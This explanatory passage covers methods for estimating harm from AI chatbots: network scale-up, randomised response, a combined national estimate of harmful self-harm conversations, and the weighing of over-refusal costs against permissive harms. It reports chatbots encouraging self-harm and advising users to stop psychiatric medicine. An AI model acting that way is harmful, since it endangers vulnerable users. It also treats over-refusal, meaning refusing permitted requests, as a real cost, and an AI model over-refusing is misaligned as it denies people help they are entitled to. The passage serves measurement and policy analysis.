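Bounds do not help if respondents hide the truth or if the victims are dead. In a method called network scale-up, researchers ask people about their acquaintances instead. The anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and colleagues developed it while trying to estimate how many people had died in the 1985 Mexico City earthquake.

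estimated total = (harmed people whom respondents know / all people whom respondents know) × population

Suppose 1,000 respondents know 300 people each and report 60 cases in which a chatbot seriously harmed an acquaintance. Together they have 300,000 acquaintances, counting a person once for each respondent who knows them, so the 60 cases are 0.02% of the total. At that rate, a country of 50 million people would have 10,000 victims.

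Few people can say how many others they know, so researchers ask how many they know from a group whose size is on record. If respondents know an average of 0.6 people called Nicola, and 0.2% of the population has that name, the average respondent knows about 300 people (0.6 / 0.002).

The method assumes that people know what has happened to their acquaintances, but they often don't know about private conversations with a chatbot. If acquaintances know about only a quarter of cases, the true total in the example is 40,000. The method also assumes that victims know as many people as everyone else does. If they know half as many, the total doubles to 80,000. Both errors are likely for lonely users who confide only in a chatbot.

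### Hiding individual answers

Some people know that a chatbot harmed them but are too ashamed to say so. Randomised response lets them answer a survey without revealing whether they were harmed. Stanley Warner published the first design in 1965, and a common later version uses a coin.

A researcher might ask 1,000 people whether they had ever stopped taking psychiatric medicine on a chatbot's advice. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads must say "yes", and those who get tails must tell the truth. Nobody can tell why a particular person said "yes", but the researcher knows that about 500 of the answers came from heads. If 530 people say "yes", about 30 of the 500 who got tails had stopped their medicine, or 6%:

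true rate = 2 × (share who say "yes") − 1 = 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06

The privacy of the coin method makes its estimate much less precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 12%, whereas a direct question would give roughly 4.5% to 7.5% if people answered honestly. The coin method would need about 18 times as many people to match that precision.

Participants also have to follow the rules. Some who get heads may refuse to say "yes" because they don't want to appear to confess. If 40 people did this, only 490 would say "yes" and the estimated rate would be −2%, which is impossible. A smaller number of refusals could go unnoticed and make the harm look rarer than it is. The method also cannot count people who do not know that a chatbot harmed them.

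### A national estimate of harmful conversations about self-harm

When no source covers the whole problem, researchers can combine several partial ones. When Mengesha and colleagues searched incident databases for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found only a few individual cases, so they also built an estimate from usage figures:

1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that about 18% were American and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to add users of other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly American users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
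2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, based on OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Adding up the weeks gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. This is the exposure.
3. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated the share of conversations with a harmful response at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

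| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The 0.56 is 1.67 divided by 3. The paper inverts the division as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is nearly right.

The researchers classify this trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per conversation is falling. The total can still rise under this label. By this estimate, there were 1.6 million more harmful responses in 2025 than in 2024, because use grew faster than the chatbots improved.

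To express their uncertainty, the researchers ran a simulation in which each harm total could vary by a factor of about two in either direction and each exposure total by a factor of about 1.5. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating", which would mean that harm per conversation was also rising.

The 58.6% is the weight the method gives to "mitigating", not the probability that chatbots became safer. With these inputs, harm per conversation clearly falls in about 82.3% of simulated cases and clearly rises in about 13.5%. The method classifies only the difference between these, 68.8%, and divides it between the two categories in the ratio 82.3 to 13.5, which gives "mitigating" about 59%. The factors of two and 1.5 were rough judgements, so the weights are less precise than they look.

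### What could be wrong with the estimate

The failure rates are the weakest figures. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million.

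OpenAI also counted any response that did not fully meet its standards, not only those that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A sympathetic reply that urged the user to stay alive but left out a helpline might have been counted, so this too may inflate the totals.

The trend is more reliable than the totals, because an error that is the same in both years cancels out. Even if the tests exaggerated failures tenfold throughout, harm per conversation still fell to 56% of its earlier level. OpenAI reported a 65% reduction in ordinary use, which is close to the assumed drop from 20% to 8% and so supports the later part of the fall. The company gave no similar figure for the larger drop from 60% to 20%.

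The exposure figures also have problems. The estimate of 243 million weekly American users, about 70% of the country's total population, probably counts many people more than once, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini adds to the traffic of both. But OpenAI's 0.15% may leave out many people who sought help for self-harm or less specific suicidal thoughts. The researchers also applied ChatGPT's figures to companion apps, which teenagers often use and which may respond very differently.

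### Checking a combined estimate

Researchers can test whether a combined estimate depends too much on one source by leaving each source out in turn. Trout and colleagues did this for their estimate that incidents per unit of AI use had fallen by about 80% in two years. The estimated fall ranged from 69% to 89%, depending on which source they left out.

This test cannot detect a bias that all the sources share, such as a general decline in reporting. The size of the fall also depends on which figures researchers compare. Trout and colleagues found that the ratio of OpenAI's moderation figures to ChatGPT messages fell by only 12.5%, though over one year instead of two.

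Better data make this kind of estimate much easier. US companies must report certain crashes involving self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5, and the weight on "mitigating" was 91%.

Sometimes the right decision is not to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues give no figure if the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. They gave none for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, because only a few cases a year were known, while seven federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches over several years.

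### Comparing harm from refusals and permissive outputs

An estimate of harmful responses leaves out the harm that AI prevents. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis must subtract it. For self-driving cars, that means crashes that human drivers would have caused. For chatbots, it includes suicides that a supportive conversation prevented, some of which might have happened under a stricter guardrail.

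Suppose a stricter guardrail on questions about medicines would block 100,000 more answers a year. Analysts estimate that those answers would have led to between 15 and 55 serious injuries, and that the refusals would lead to five because some people would delay treatment. Since the injuries are equally serious, the analysts can subtract one number from the other without deciding how bad an injury is. The guardrail would prevent a net 10 to 50 injuries.

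What remains is the cost to almost 100,000 people who got no answer but suffered no injury. To compare this with the injuries, the analysts have to decide how many such refusals are as bad as one serious injury. The guardrail is worthwhile if the chosen number is above the break-even weight:

break-even weight = refusals without injury / injuries prevented on balance

This is about 10,000 if the guardrail prevents 10 injuries and about 2,000 if it prevents 50.

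| One serious injury is as bad as | Guardrail prevents 10 injuries | Guardrail prevents 50 injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 refusals | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 5,000 refusals | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 20,000 refusals | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

A better estimate of the missing injuries would change the decision only for someone whose weight is between 2,000 and 10,000. People with weights of 1,000 and 20,000 would disagree even with perfect data.

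The answer is also uncertain because evidence on injuries from refusals is limited. If refusals led to 60 injuries instead of five, the guardrail would cause more injuries than it prevented, and no weight could make it worthwhile on these grounds.

When injuries differ in severity, analysts need a more detailed scale. Health economists often use the disability-adjusted life year, which adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness or disability, weighted by severity on a scale from 0 to 1. Analysts could use it to compare a fatal overdose with a month of untreated pain. But it leaves out losses unrelated to health, such as a protest flyer that a chatbot refused to write.

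### Why the weights are an ethical judgement

No experiment can show how many wasted minutes are as bad as a death. If a million people each lose ten minutes to an over-refusal, they lose 19 years in total. Someone who adds up the time would count this as a serious loss, but others may believe that no number of brief annoyances can outweigh a life.

People also disagree about whether equal injuries should always count equally. Some people would give more weight to harm to children and third-party victims, because a girl whose classmates make a fake nude image of her has not accepted any of the danger, while an adult who asks about the risks of a recreational drug has accepted some. Others would hold a company more responsible for harm from its chatbot's advice than for harm that follows a refusal, though a patient who went without treatment because of a refusal might object.

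A developer could survey its users and adopt the average weight they give each harm, but the survey would leave out many of the people who were injured. Even a representative survey would show only what most people prefer, and they might prefer a convenience whose risks fall mainly on others. If the developer published the estimated harms separately from the weights, a patients' group or a parents' organisation could at least repeat the calculation with its own weights.
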